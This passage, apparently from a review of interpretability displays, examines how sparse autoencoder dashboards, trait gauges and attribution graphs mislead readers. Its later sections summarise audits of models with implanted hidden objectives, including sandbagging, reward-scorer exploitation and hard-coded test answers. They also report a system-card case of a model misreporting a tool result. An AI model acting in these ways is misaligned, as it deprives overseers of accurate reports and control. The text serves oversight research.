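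Automatic scoring can miss the problem too. To score a label, researchers typically have a second AI model use it to pick out the texts on which the feature fires from a mix that includes random texts. A harmful request that the feature missed would lower the score, because the second model would wrongly pick it. But only 810 of the 999,800 messages on which the feature doesn't fire are harmful, so a random sample of ten would include a missed request less than 1 per cent of the time. The label would probably score well even though the feature's sensitivity is 19 per cent.

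### A neuron whose meaning changed with the dataset

The strongest examples also depend on which texts the researchers search. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the sentences that most activated individual neurons in BERT's last layer. Among questions from the website Quora, the top sentences for neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia described events and began with a date, and those from novels described characters taking objects out of pockets and briefcases. Each set seemed to have a clear subject, but the three subjects were unrelated.

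To find out how common this was, the researchers looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. They knew which collection a set came from, but not whether it contained top sentences or random ones. Some of the top sentences were for real neurons and others for random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of neurons. Two people judged each set:

| Sentences shown | Sets | Both saw a pattern | Only one did |
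|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Ten at random | 29 | 14% | 38% |

People seldom agreed on a pattern in random sentences, so the patterns they found in the top sentences were mostly real. But these patterns appeared as often for random directions as for neurons, so finding one is almost no evidence that a neuron stands for a concept. Across four collections of sentences, the researchers counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron.

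Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences have similar activations, so the top ten in any direction tend to be close together and have something in common. Each collection of sentences also occupies its own region, which is why the top sentences in each are about a different subject. Some of the patterns may also have come from the annotators, who differed widely in how many they found.

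A few meanings did hold up. Within a single collection, about a quarter of the pairs of a neuron and a common word showed a steady trend, with the word becoming more or less frequent as the neuron's activation rose. Only 1.9 per cent of pairs showed such a trend in all four collections. The study used whole sentences and ordinary neurons, not sparse autoencoder features, but a modern dashboard can still mislead in the same way if all its examples come from one collection of texts.

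### Tidy features that miss their own concept

Tian and colleagues measured the sensitivity of features without using labels. For each feature, they gave a language model 15 texts on which the feature fired and asked it to write ten similar ones. The feature's sensitivity was the share of the new texts on which it fired. They sampled 10,000 of about a million features in an autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and kept the 2,061 that fired often enough and did not need a long context.

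Most of the 1,347 features whose labels scored at least 0.9 for interpretability also did well on sensitivity, but 82 (about 6 per cent) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had 0.2 or less. Eight features with label scores over 0.9 had a sensitivity of zero, meaning they fired on none of the ten new texts. Three of the eight may be false alarms, because the new texts opened with the words that should have triggered the feature, leaving no earlier context. The sample is also small, so a feature with a true sensitivity of 0.2 would fire on none of the ten texts about 11 per cent of the time.

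Tian and colleagues asked human judges, who did not know where each text came from, whether the new texts resembled the old ones. The judges rated 79 per cent of the texts that had failed to trigger a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83 per cent of the texts that did trigger it, so the failures seem genuine. The study excluded about four in five features of the largest autoencoders, including all the rare ones, so the 6 per cent figure may not hold for the whole set.

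One known cause of low sensitivity is feature absorption. An autoencoder may have one feature for mathematics and another for algebra. Training penalizes using both on a text about algebra more than using one, so the mathematics feature can end up inactive on such texts. Its dashboard will show only mathematical texts, with no sign that the feature misses algebra.

Larger autoencoders, which researchers build to capture finer concepts, had lower sensitivity on average, at 0.85 to 0.87 with a million features compared with 0.92 to 0.94 with 65,000. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found another cause of low sensitivity in a design called TopK, which keeps only the k highest-scoring features for each token. For example, if k is 2 and three features score 5.0, 3.1 and 3.0, a slight rewording could change the last two scores to 3.0 and 3.1. TopK would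 then drop the second feature, although its score had barely changed.

Huang and colleagues tested this by paraphrasing texts for GPT-2, an older language model. As k rose from 32 to 128, the average sensitivity of rare features fell from 0.645 to 0.497, while the autoencoder copied the activations more accurately. Features closest to the cutoff disappeared after 94.1 per cent of paraphrases, compared with 0.6 per cent for those furthest above it. Common features remained fairly stable. Changing the training raised the sensitivity of rare features by 8.83 percentage points. Some rare features may respond to exact wording, which a paraphrase is supposed to change, so not every disappearance is a fault. But an overseer looking for something unusual will often depend on rare features.

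### Labels that name the wrong thing

Labels can also be wrong about the cases in which a feature does fire. Ronge and colleagues set out to test claims that Anthropic had made about its own models. They confirmed that an autoencoder can produce recognisable features and that changing a feature can alter what the model writes. But they also found features like these:

| Label (shortened) | What made the feature fire |
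|---|---|
| "references to coffee" | the letters "coff", including in "coffin" |
| "the word 'Morocco'" | the letters "mor", including in "morsel" and "morals" |
| "exposure to hazards or influential experiences" | the word "exposure", including in photography |
| "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" | phrases such as "cup of poison", but not "coffee" alone |
| "mentions of climate change and its impacts" | 96.67 per cent of all tokens |

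If one token in a thousand concerned climate change, the last feature's precision for that subject would be about 0.1 per cent. Its sensitivity could still be perfect, because it fires on nearly everything. A careful reader would notice the problem from the density figure, but the label is shorter and comes first. On a page like this, the label is the best candidate for what Elby calls the compelling visual attribute, and a reader who took it literally would think the feature detects climate change.

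Labels also failed to distinguish similar features. Layer 18 had five features with labels about coffee or drinks. Ronge and colleagues wrote ten terms to fit each label and measured how strongly all five features fired on them. The matching feature fired most strongly for only two of the five sets, while random guessing would get one right on average. Three features in other layers had the same label, "references to coffee", but fired on different parts of a text about coffee.

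Ronge and colleagues picked these cases by hand and acknowledge that they are not a representative sample, so the cases show that labels can fail but not how often. A label that names the wrong thing is unfaithful and could mislead even a reader who understands dashboards perfectly. The examples shown for a feature with low sensitivity are accurate, but a reader would be wrong to assume that the feature fires on every similar text.

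### High scores from random networks

Label scores are less reassuring because models with random weights can produce them too. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran the kind of test on autoencoders that Adebayo and colleagues had run on heat maps. They took models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to about 7 billion parameters, and replaced the trained weights with random numbers of similar size. They then trained autoencoders on the activations of the original and random models and had another model label the features.

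In many cases, especially with the larger models, the labels scored about as well for the random networks as for the trained ones. As a control, Heap and colleagues fed a trained model random noise instead of words, and the scores dropped almost to chance. The labels for random networks probably score well because text already has a sparse structure, with most words absent from most sentences, and a random network preserves some of it. A feature of a random network can fire reliably on "coffee" because the word always enters the network in the same form.

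Such a label can correctly describe when the feature fires, but it doesn't show that the model has learned anything about coffee. Heap and colleagues did find that the features of random networks tended to fire on one word or a few, while those in the later layers of trained models fired on a wider range of words. The scores didn't reflect this difference.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model intact. They instead fixed some of the autoencoder's weights at random values, or kept them close to a random starting point, and trained the rest. Interpretability scores fell only from 0.90 to 0.87. A defender could reply that the trained part may have learned enough to make the features meaningful, so the result casts more doubt on the scores than on the features.

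The researchers also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, so they could check which ones an autoencoder recovered. In the more realistic version, some features were common and others rare. Four types of autoencoder each accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the activations, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43 per cent. All four found mainly the most common features, so a set of dashboards could look complete while leaving out many rare concepts.

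Better measures may be possible. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) tested several on autoencoders for image models, using photographs with known concepts, and some clearly separated trained autoencoders from untrained ones. But the measures require lists of concepts that people have marked in advance, and nobody has such a list for everything a language model might represent.

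The usual scores also vary for reasons unrelated to the feature. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) rescored the same features using different texts, random draws of examples and label-writing models. On three of four measures, the ten best features from one random draw overlapped with the ten best from another about as much as chance would predict. Average scores remained fairly stable, which hid the problem. An auditor who inspects only the highest-scoring features may therefore be looking at a nearly random selection.

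### Developers' caveats and attempted remedies

Anthropic's researchers have warned about some of these problems, but a dashboard leaves out most of their warnings. In 2023 they wrote that several meanings "may be hiding in low activations", as quoted by Ronge and colleagues. In 2024 they described automatic labels as hypotheses and noted that you can't tell from a label about discrimination whether the feature increases or reduces it. They also found that how strongly a feature fires is a poor guide to how much it affects the output.

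The simplest remedy is to show examples from the whole range of activations. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) found that labels scored significantly lower on randomly chosen passages than on a mixture of random and top ones, though the features still scored better than the alternatives it tested. Labels therefore fit the strongest activations best, and a reader who sees only those will overestimate how well the labels fit overall. Kim and colleagues divide each feature's examples into four bands by strength and show five from each, so weak activations get as much space as strong ones.

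Careful sampling can make checking more examples affordable. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) had online workers rate labels for the neurons of image models. Choosing informative images and combining the ratings statistically cut the estimated cost of the study from $108,000 to $720.

Showing more activations doesn't reveal low sensitivity, because every example still comes from a text on which the feature fired. To detect low sensitivity, readers need texts on which it did not fire. Random ones are nearly useless, as the arithmetic for harmful requests shows. Near misses, which resemble the feature's examples but do not trigger it, are informative, and Tian and colleagues' method produces them. A dashboard could show them beside the top examples, along with the share of similar texts that the feature missed.

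A third remedy is steering, in which researchers add a multiple of the feature's direction to the model's activations and see how the output changes. When Ronge and colleagues strengthened feature 9463, Llama continued "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita. Steering also exposed one of the wrong labels. When they suppressed the supposed coffee feature that fired on "coff" and gave the model a sentence about a funeral, it wrote "casket" instead of "coffin".

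The results of steering depend heavily on its strength. When a tennis feature was steered at strength 1, the model's answer for its favourite sport changed from baseball to soccer, and it became tennis only at strength 2. A researcher who had stopped at 1 might have rejected a correct label. Steering also cannot measure sensitivity, because it forces the feature on or off. The imaginary feature for harmful requests might steer the model perfectly and still fail to activate on 81 per cent of them.

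### What readers concluded

Few studies have recorded what people believed after reading a dashboard. Bolukbasi and colleagues recorded the patterns they saw themselves, and Tian and colleagues' judges compared texts without saying what they thought a feature meant. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) came closer by having people name two features of an image model from five top images each, then predict the features' activations on a mixture of top and random images. One feature responded to bodies of water. If it had ignored most lakes, the test would probably not have shown this, because few random images would have contained a lake.

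DECODE provides the most detailed evidence about experts. Kim and colleagues asked three researchers with one to three years of interpretability experience to sort the 16,384 features of an autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B. The interface showed examples from all four bands, three labels by different models and a set of scores. Each expert spent about two hours, judged around a hundred features by hand, and left the rest to software that learned from their choices. All three had similar results for the full set, with 45 to 51 per cent of features having good labels and 43 to 46 per cent firing on examples with no coherent pattern. These percentages are rough, because the software's choices were much less accurate than the experts' own.

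The experts were better than the scores at finding features without a pattern. A rule based only on scores identified 10 per cent of these features and classed 58 per cent as well explained, while the experts identified 67 to 87 per cent. One of the researchers who built DECODE decided the correct answers with help from an AI model, so the figures measure agreement with that person's judgement. The experts also disagreed with one another, mainly about how strict to be.

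Comparing the pages for different features sometimes exposed faults that no single page revealed. One feature fired on words that begin with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which had its own feature.

The order in which the experts read a page may also have affected their judgements. One expert read a summary of the labels before the examples and later reversed three judgements, which Kim and colleagues attribute to the labels' influence. For a feature summarised as "missing", this expert found few matching examples and rejected the labels, then accepted them after noticing phrases such as "citation omitted". That reversal may have been correct. The other two experts formed their own ideas from the examples first and did not do this, but three people are too few to show that the order made the difference.

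None of these studies compared people shown the strongest examples with people shown a sample from the whole range, to test how well each group could predict when the feature would fire and when it would not. DECODE's examples could not have revealed low sensitivity either. One expert asked for a way to type in a sentence and see whether the feature fired, much as Ronge and colleagues had done with "coffin".

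## Trait displays and attribution graphs used by builders and auditors

Builders and auditors usually have to judge a single model or transcript. Trait displays and attribution graphs suit that job better than activation dashboards, which describe one feature across thousands of texts. A trait display shows a model's activations as gauges with labels such as "honest" or "sycophantic" (given to flattery). An attribution graph uses arrows to show which features contributed to a particular answer. AI developers already publish safety findings based on trait directions and attribution graphs.

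### From paired prompts to a gauge

To build a flattery gauge, researchers look for a direction in the model's activations that goes with flattery. They write pairs of instructions, one telling the model to flatter the user and the other telling it to be frank, and have the model answer the same questions under each. Then they average the activations for each set of answers and subtract:

b = (average when flattering) − (average when frank).

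Researchers call b a persona vector. The score of a new activation a is

s = (a · b) / (length of b),

which measures how far a lies along b. Suppose an activation had only two numbers, and the averages were (4, 1) and (1, 5). Then b is (3, −4), with a length of 5, and an activation of (2, 0) scores 6/5 = 1.2. The quite different activation (6, 3) also scores 1.2, because the score ignores everything except the position along b.

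The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents persona vectors as a way to monitor and control a model's traits without retraining it. In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) turned these vectors into a display for people who design their own chatbots. They computed eight vectors for a small Llama model and gave each end of a vector its own gauge, so a positive score on one vector fills the "sycophantic" gauge and leaves the "honest" gauge at zero. To put the gauges on a common scale, they had another AI model write instructions that expressed each trait as strongly as possible, then divided scores by the highest score these instructions produced.

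If the highest score for flattery were 4, the activation in the example would appear as 30 per cent. This means that the user's instructions moved the activation 30 per cent as far as the most extreme test instructions did. The software computes the figure from the last token of the instructions, before the chatbot has said anything. A user could easily misread "30 per cent sycophantic" as meaning that the chatbot will flatter in three replies out of ten.

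The gauges form a sunburst, a ring of wedges around the chatbot's avatar. Desirable traits are on a green band, harmful ones on red and neutral ones on grey, and a longer wedge means a higher score. Karny and colleagues wanted the outline to reveal a chatbot's personality at a glance, but it doesn't show that some wedges are much less reliable than others. When another model wrote instructions for five levels of each trait, the requested level accounted for 73 to 90 per cent of the variation in the scores for traits such as empathy and toxicity. It accounted for about 56 per cent for sycophancy and only 34 per cent for hallucination, the tendency to make things up. Shorter instructions also produced more extreme scores than longer ones with the same meaning, so shortening a sentence might change the chatbot's apparent personality.

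This check shows that the scores follow the wording of the instructions, but not that the finished chatbot behaves as the gauges indicate.

### Trust without better foresight

Karny and colleagues asked 80 people in the United States to each design a chatbot for emotional support. Each person wrote instructions for their bot and predicted its traits on scales from 0 to 10. Then 42 saw the sunburst and the other 38 saw only definitions of the traits. All had ten minutes to chat with their bot and could revise their instructions.

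The predictions differed significantly from the scores on 11 of the 15 traits that could be analysed. People expected their chatbots to be more empathetic, encouraging, factual and honest, and less sycophantic, than the scores indicated. Karny and colleagues conclude that people have biased mental models of how instructions affect a chatbot. But they compared the predictions with the gauge scores rather than with what the chatbots said. The two scales also had no common unit, and they acknowledge that converting one to the other may have made people's predictions look too extreme. The predictions were positively correlated with the scores on all 15 traits (0.68 for empathy), so people had some idea of what their instructions would do.

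Everyone made these predictions before the sunburst appeared, so the errors cannot show whether the display improved or worsened anyone's understanding. The comparison between the two groups came afterwards:

| Average | With sunburst | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot (1 to 7) | 5.60 | 5.13 |
| Reached the desired character (1 to 7) | 6.21 | 5.97 |
| Versions of the instructions | 1.64 | 1.58 |
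| Messages sent | 8.19 | 9.13 |

Only the difference in trust was significant. The groups were about equally confident that they could predict unintended behaviour, and their final chatbots scored similarly. Yet people rated the sunburst 5.98 out of 7 for helpfulness, and most wanted to use it again.

Karny and colleagues consider the higher trust harmless, or even useful. They write that, "rather than causing overconfidence", the display seems to have built trust by letting people see how their instructions affected the model. They are right that people did not claim to predict the chatbot better, but people can trust a chatbot too much without overrating their ability to predict it. If they trust it more without being better able to tell when it will fail, they may rely on it when they shouldn't.

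The study could not determine whether the extra trust was deserved, because it included no chatbots known to be unreliable. It also measured how confident people were in their predictions after the chat, but not how accurate those predictions were. One participant did use the display as a warning when it showed honesty as a low priority despite the instructions. The chatbot then "presented false information". Shuffling the wedges among the labels could test whether trust depends on what the sunburst shows or merely on having one, much as Kaur and colleagues gave data scientists scrambled plots.

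Even the rise in trust is uncertain. The group that would see the sunburst trusted its chatbots slightly more beforehand, though not significantly, and the change in trust did not differ significantly between the groups. The difference at the end was significant (p = 0.042), but it was the only significant result among ten such comparisons. The safest conclusion is that people liked the display a great deal, but nobody has shown that it helped them predict anything.

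### Drawing the steps behind one answer

Attribution graphs are meant to show how a model got from a question to an answer, which a gauge does not show. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe in *Circuit Tracing* how they made such graphs for two of Anthropic's models.

They first trained a replacement for the model's units. Like a sparse autoencoder, it activates only a few of its many features at a time, but it learns to reproduce what the units pass on to later layers. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the largest version had 30 million features. The largest replacement for a smaller, 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on half of a set of test prompts that excluded the easiest ones.

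A replacement model that matches the original's output half the time is not accurate enough to explain a particular answer. For each prompt, the researchers therefore add whatever correction makes the two outputs identical. They also copy the original's attention weights and keep them fixed. Because the correction guarantees identical outputs, the match is not evidence that the replacement works in the same way as the original.

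Next, the software draws an arrow from each active feature to the later features it affects. The strength of an arrow is

(activation of the first feature) × (weight between the two).

Suppose a feature that makes the model say "Austin" receives 2 × 1.5 = 3 from a feature for Texas, 1 × 1 = 1 from a feature for capitals, and 2 from the corrections. The two named features account for 4 of the total of 6. The other 2 comes from computation that the graph cannot explain.

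Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the software removes the features and arrows that contribute least. Ameisen and colleagues give an example in which the model completes an acronym. The completeness score estimates how much of the input to the important features the remaining ones explain:

| Features and other nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
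| 55 (the usual setting) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

A graph that is easier to read therefore explains less. Many pruned graphs are still too large, so the researchers group related features by hand into a single labeled box. For one acronym, they combined three features for the word "digital" because only its first letter mattered. They tried to automate the grouping, but no method covered all the cases they needed.

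Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, use the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" as their introductory example. The finished diagram has arrows from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. To check it, they suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated the California features from another prompt, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the Texas step is real. The full graph also contained direct connections from Dallas to Austin, so the two-step chain was only part of how the model reached its answer.

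### What the arrows leave out

An attribution graph with "Dallas", "Texas" and "Austin" in boxes does not establish that the model went through these steps one after another, that nothing else mattered, or that two boxes without an arrow between them had no effect on each other. Someone who reads the graph literally may draw these conclusions because it looks like a train of thought. The graph's makers warn about most of them.

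Lindsey and colleagues report that their attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published examples are success cases. A reader who knows only the published diagrams will overestimate how often the method works. They also describe the diagrams as "highly distilled and subjectively determined simplifications". Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), which announced a public version of the software, states that the graphs "(partially) reveal" a model's steps.

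The largest gap in the original method is that it does not explain attention. Because the attention weights stay fixed, the graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why the model moved it. Ameisen and colleagues asked a model in which year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced the answer "B" back to the tokens around that option but did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct. An auditor investigating why an agent chose one action from a list could get an equally uninformative explanation. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) has since added explanations of attention to the graphs, and Neuronpedia hosts replications and extensions by researchers from several organisations.

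Attribution graphs also omit features that did not activate, even though their inactivity can explain an answer. Lindsey and colleagues found features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that represent being unable to answer a question and that familiar names suppress. If the model invents a fact about a familiar name, what matters may be that these features stayed off, but an ordinary graph shows only active features. Ameisen and colleagues could not trace why the model refused a request written in scrambled letters, because the corrections made up nearly all of the graph around the request.

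The replacement model may also reach the right output by different steps from the original. To measure this, Ameisen and colleagues compared the influence of one feature on another in the graph with the effect of switching off the first feature in the original model. The rank correlation was 0.72, so the graph is a useful but inexact guide. When they made the same change in both models, the effects were fairly similar one layer later but diverged more with each layer after that.

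Weak arrows can also matter more than they seem to. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that had learned in training to add chocolate to recipes. When someone asked for the best ingredient for a soup, it answered "Chocolate". The features they expected to be responsible had only a weak path to this answer, and several other paths were stronger. Yet when they pushed those features in the opposite direction, the answer changed to "vegetables". Pushing features in the opposite direction is more drastic than switching them off, but an auditor who had dismissed the weak path would have missed a way to change the answer.

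The people who build these graphs sometimes misread them too. Ameisen and colleagues studied how a model adds two numbers, a task simple enough for them to plot each feature's response to every pair of two-digit numbers. They had made "numerous mistakes" when they labelled the features from example texts alone. For example, they thought that a feature that responds to adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 responded to any sum ending in 5. Checking every case let them correct such mistakes, but they doubt that their labels are as accurate for subjects such as refusals, where nobody can list all the cases. This is some of the clearest evidence that expertise does not prevent misreading, though it comes from their own recollection and they do not say how many labels were wrong.

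### Blind audits and a benchmark

In an auditing game, one group of researchers gives a model a hidden flaw and another group tries to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 game run by Marks and colleagues in which three of four teams found a model's hidden objective. The result is encouraging, but the count alone doesn't show how much any display contributed. In another game, run by Taylor and colleagues, access to a model's inputs and outputs was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests. This suggests that auditors may need some way to look inside a model, but not that any particular display would be enough.

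Lindsey and colleagues later used attribution graphs to examine the model from the first game, which had been trained in a way that led it to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers. They found a feature for these flaws that was active in all 100 of the short conversations they tried. When they gave the model the same questions without the conversation format, the feature was active in only one of 100. When they suppressed this and related features, the probability that the model would add an unwanted verse to a poem fell from about 48 to 12 per cent. But they already knew the hidden objective when they interpreted the features, so their work shows that a graph can help explain a known flaw in a model, which is easier than finding an unknown one.

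Games with human teams are hard to repeat, because nobody can take part again after learning the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and used an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the auditor. The agent could always chat with the model it was auditing, and in most setups it had one extra tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour, and another model judged whether any of them was right.

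With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0 per cent by using a helper model to generate many varied prompts and returning the resulting texts, without using the tested model's internal states. On the easiest group of models, tools that used internal states raised success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on average. On the half of the models trained in a more demanding way, they lowered it by about four percentage points.

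One of these tools resembled a set of activation dashboards. It ran 50 general prompts through the model, listed the strongest sparse autoencoder features at each token, and kept only the places where another AI model judged that the features had a common theme. It gave little benefit overall, but it clearly helped with one of the easiest models, which was sceptical of AI regulation. The agent identified this scepticism in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the features. The list included features for AI governance and criticism of government, which prompted the agent to ask about AI policy. Taken as a single comparison, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but Sheshadri and colleagues chose this case as an illustration from many combinations of behaviours and tools. Other tools did better on the same model, including one that describes activations in words, which succeeded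 in 14 of 16 runs.

In another case, the agent failed even though the features were relevant. The hidden behaviour was to write code that only appeared to solve a problem, by hard-coding the answers to its tests. The list included features for the format of programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and never probed for the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues use the term "tool-to-agent gap" to describe how a tool can produce relevant evidence without improving the auditor's conclusion.

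Some tools misled the agent. One shifted the model's activations in a direction associated with honesty and showed its answers with and without the shift. The altered model often confessed to faults it did not have, and the agent then investigated the false confessions. The agent's success rate fell to 22.3 per cent, well below its rate with chat alone. It seems to have assumed that answers shifted towards "honesty" were true. The direction's name makes that mistake easy, though here the agent was reading altered text rather than a gauge.

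Human auditors or a more capable AI model might do better than Haiku 4.5. The agent also received lists and text, so colour and shape could not have distracted it. But the implanted behaviours came from narrow training, which may leave clearer traces than flaws that develop on their own, so real audits could be harder than the benchmark.

### Activation evidence in system cards

Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a case in which a feature label and an attribution graph suggested different explanations for the model's behavior. During testing, a software tool gave the model the wrong answer to a mathematics problem, 492 instead of 491, and the model told the user that the tool had returned 491. According to Anthropic, an initial analysis found features related to bugs and deception, so the investigators considered whether the model had intended to deceive.

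The attribution graph suggested a less worrying cause. The model had already worked out 491 while reading the question, and this earlier result overrode the tool's answer. An overseer who looked only at the deception label would probably have concluded that the model meant to lie.

The label had some basis, however, because features for deception and false information were active after the model had written 491. Anthropic also used an activation oracle, a version of the model trained to describe activations in words, which described the assistant at that moment as about to complete "a deceptive response". Anthropic concludes that the wrong report came from the earlier calculation and that the model then recognised the discrepancy. On this account, the deception features fired too late to have caused the answer, so they are poor evidence of a motive but some evidence that the model registered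 that its report was false.

Anthropic's account of the case does not include an experiment that suppressed the earlier result to see whether the model would then report 492. Without one, the benign explanation remains a hypothesis by the standard Lindsey and colleagues set for their own graphs. Either way, the user received a false report about the tool, and an overseer can object to that without knowing the cause.

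Activation evidence was more clearly useful when early versions of Opus 4.6 unexpectedly answered English messages in other languages. In five such conversations, the oracle's descriptions mentioned the language the model would switch to long before the switch, and more often than they mentioned other languages. The model had apparently inferred the user's native language. But because the model switched languages in all five conversations, they don't show how often the descriptions mention another language, such as Russian, when the model goes on to answer in English. An overseer would also need that rate to use the oracle as a warning.

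The same card describes a control that would improve many trait displays. Anthropic derived directions from contrasting prompts about whether the model was in a test, then suppressed each direction and measured how the model's behaviour changed. It did the same with directions from irrelevant pairs, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it. Suppressing one of the test-related directions moderately increased misbehaviour, while suppressing the irrelevant ones had much smaller effects. A gauge could also show how far the readings for a few irrelevant directions move on the same text, so that people could tell a notable reading from ordinary variation.

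Anthropic also published a system card for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. *White-Box Interpretability*, an online summary of the card, describes software that flagged training transcripts when a feature's activation reached the 99th percentile. If the percentile comes from the same set of transcripts, the software will flag about 1 in 100 of them for each feature, or 1,000 out of 100,000, even if the model never misbehaves. A flag therefore means that the activation was high for that feature, not that the transcript is dangerous, much as a red cell in the auditor's grid meant only that a value was high for its row.

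One feature in that card, labeled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing", was active when the model proposed emptying some files instead of deleting them. The label suggests the model felt bad about what it was doing, but it may be no more accurate than the "coffee" label on the feature that fired on "coffin".

### When the reader is another AI system

Other AI systems processed some of the activation evidence for Opus 4.6 before people saw it, as they did with the findings from Anthropic's natural language autoencoder. An automated process chose features for concepts such as deception and distress, and Claude then filtered the transcripts those features had flagged. In the benchmark, one model checked the feature lists for coherence, a second investigated, and a third judged the result.

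An AI agent that receives a list has no coloured patch to look at first, which removes some of the causes of misreading that physics teachers worry about. But using an agent also adds a step at which relevant evidence can be lost. If Claude filters out an important transcript, the human reviewer never sees it and has no reason to suspect that anything is missing.

An activation oracle describes a model's activations in fluent English instead of showing a pattern of colours. The oracle for Opus 4.6 writes 256 tokens about every activation, regardless of how much there is to describe. If it writes that the assistant is "about to" deceive, readers can easily mistake this for a report of the model's intention, although another model wrote it and may be wrong.

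The games recorded whether a team found the hidden flaw, and the benchmark recorded whether one of ten guesses was right, but none of these audits measured the auditors' mental models. An auditor can succeed despite misunderstanding a tool, perhaps because a misleading label happens to point to the right subject, and can fail after reading every feature correctly, as Haiku 4.5 may have done with the programming features. Karny and colleagues came closer when they asked people to predict a chatbot's traits, but their participants were members of the public who had not yet seen the display. To test auditors, researchers would need to ask them what they think a gauge or an arrow means and what they expect the model to do next, then compare their answers with those of auditors who worked without the display.

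## Where expert reviewers resemble students and where they do not

Eight kinds of picture, two from physics teaching and six from AI, each have a prominent feature that suggests something the picture does not encode. Researchers have tested some of these pictures on readers much more thoroughly than others.

| Picture | What catches the eye | Suggested meaning | Actual meaning | Readers tested | Result |
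|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed graphs and wave diagrams | Crossing lines, the crests of a curve | The cars meet; the crest is higher up in space | The speeds are equal; the field is stronger | School and college students | Many gave the wrong meaning, and a different picture changed their answers |
| Bloch sphere | A globe | A photon is a small ball | The arrow's direction gives the qubit's state | 21 physics teachers, 146 pupils | Pupils learned from it, but nobody reported whether they pictured a ball |
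| Attention map | A bright word | The model relied on this word | One weight in a longer calculation | Online workers, employees, medical experts, three graduate students | Altered maps misled the three students; there is little other direct evidence |
| Heat map | A red patch | The model recognised disease here | The output is sensitive to these pixels | Hundreds of clinicians | Many followed wrong answers with or without maps; maps helped in some trials |
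| Feature-importance plot | A spike, a long bar | A fact about people's incomes | How an input moves the model's prediction | Data scientists | Many misdescribed an axis, and some accepted a planted fault; nine of ten at a bank noticed a similar one |
| Feature visualisation | A recognisable object | The unit detects this object | The image that activates the unit most | Online workers, some experts | Slightly better predictions than with no picture; no direct test for false beliefs |
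| Activation dashboard | The label and the top examples | The feature fires whenever the concept appears, and only then | The strongest cases out of thousands | Three interpretability researchers, a few annotators | Some labels were wrong, but hardly anyone recorded what readers believed |
| Trait gauges and attribution graphs | A long wedge, a chain of boxes | The chatbot will act this way; the model took these steps | A position along one direction; some of the influences on one answer | 80 members of the public, the graphs' makers, an AI agent | Slightly more trust but no sign of better predictions; the makers recalled labelling mistakes |

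The evidence that pictures cause false beliefs is strongest where researchers asked readers what a picture meant, as they did with wave diagrams and feature-importance plots. It is weakest for dashboards and attribution graphs, which are closest to current safety work, and none of the experiments included professional AI auditors. Readers are tempted to see an object or a place in a physics diagram, but in an AI display they are usually tempted to see something mental, such as honesty or the recognition of a disease.

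### What experts see in a physics problem

In a well-known experiment on expertise in physics, described in *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981) gave 24 textbook problems to eight advanced doctoral students and eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics. The experiment used no pictures. The participants grouped the problems by how they would solve them, without pencil and paper. The undergraduates mostly grouped them by the objects described, such as blocks on slopes or rotating discs. The doctoral students grouped them by the law needed for the solution, such as the conservation of energy, even when the problems looked nothing alike. The doctoral students also took longer on the first attempt, about 45 seconds per problem compared with 30, probably because finding the law takes an extra step.

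The obvious features of a problem can lead to a wrong answer. In a later part of the research, people described how they would approach a problem in which a block falls onto a spring and compresses it. The question was how far the spring would compress at most. One novice thought of gravity and of springs, and set the two forces equal:

Mg = kx,

where M is the block's mass, g is the strength of gravity, k is the stiffness of the spring and x is the compression. A physicist noticed that the situation had a clear beginning and end with no energy lost in between, and set the energies equal. If the block falls a distance X before it touches the spring, this gives

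Mg(X + x) = ½kx².

A 1-kilogram block falls 0.4 metres onto a spring with a stiffness of 100 newtons per metre. With g rounded to 10, the novice's equation gives a maximum compression of 0.1 metres and the physicist's gives 0.4. The forces balance at 0.1 metres, but the block is still moving at that point.

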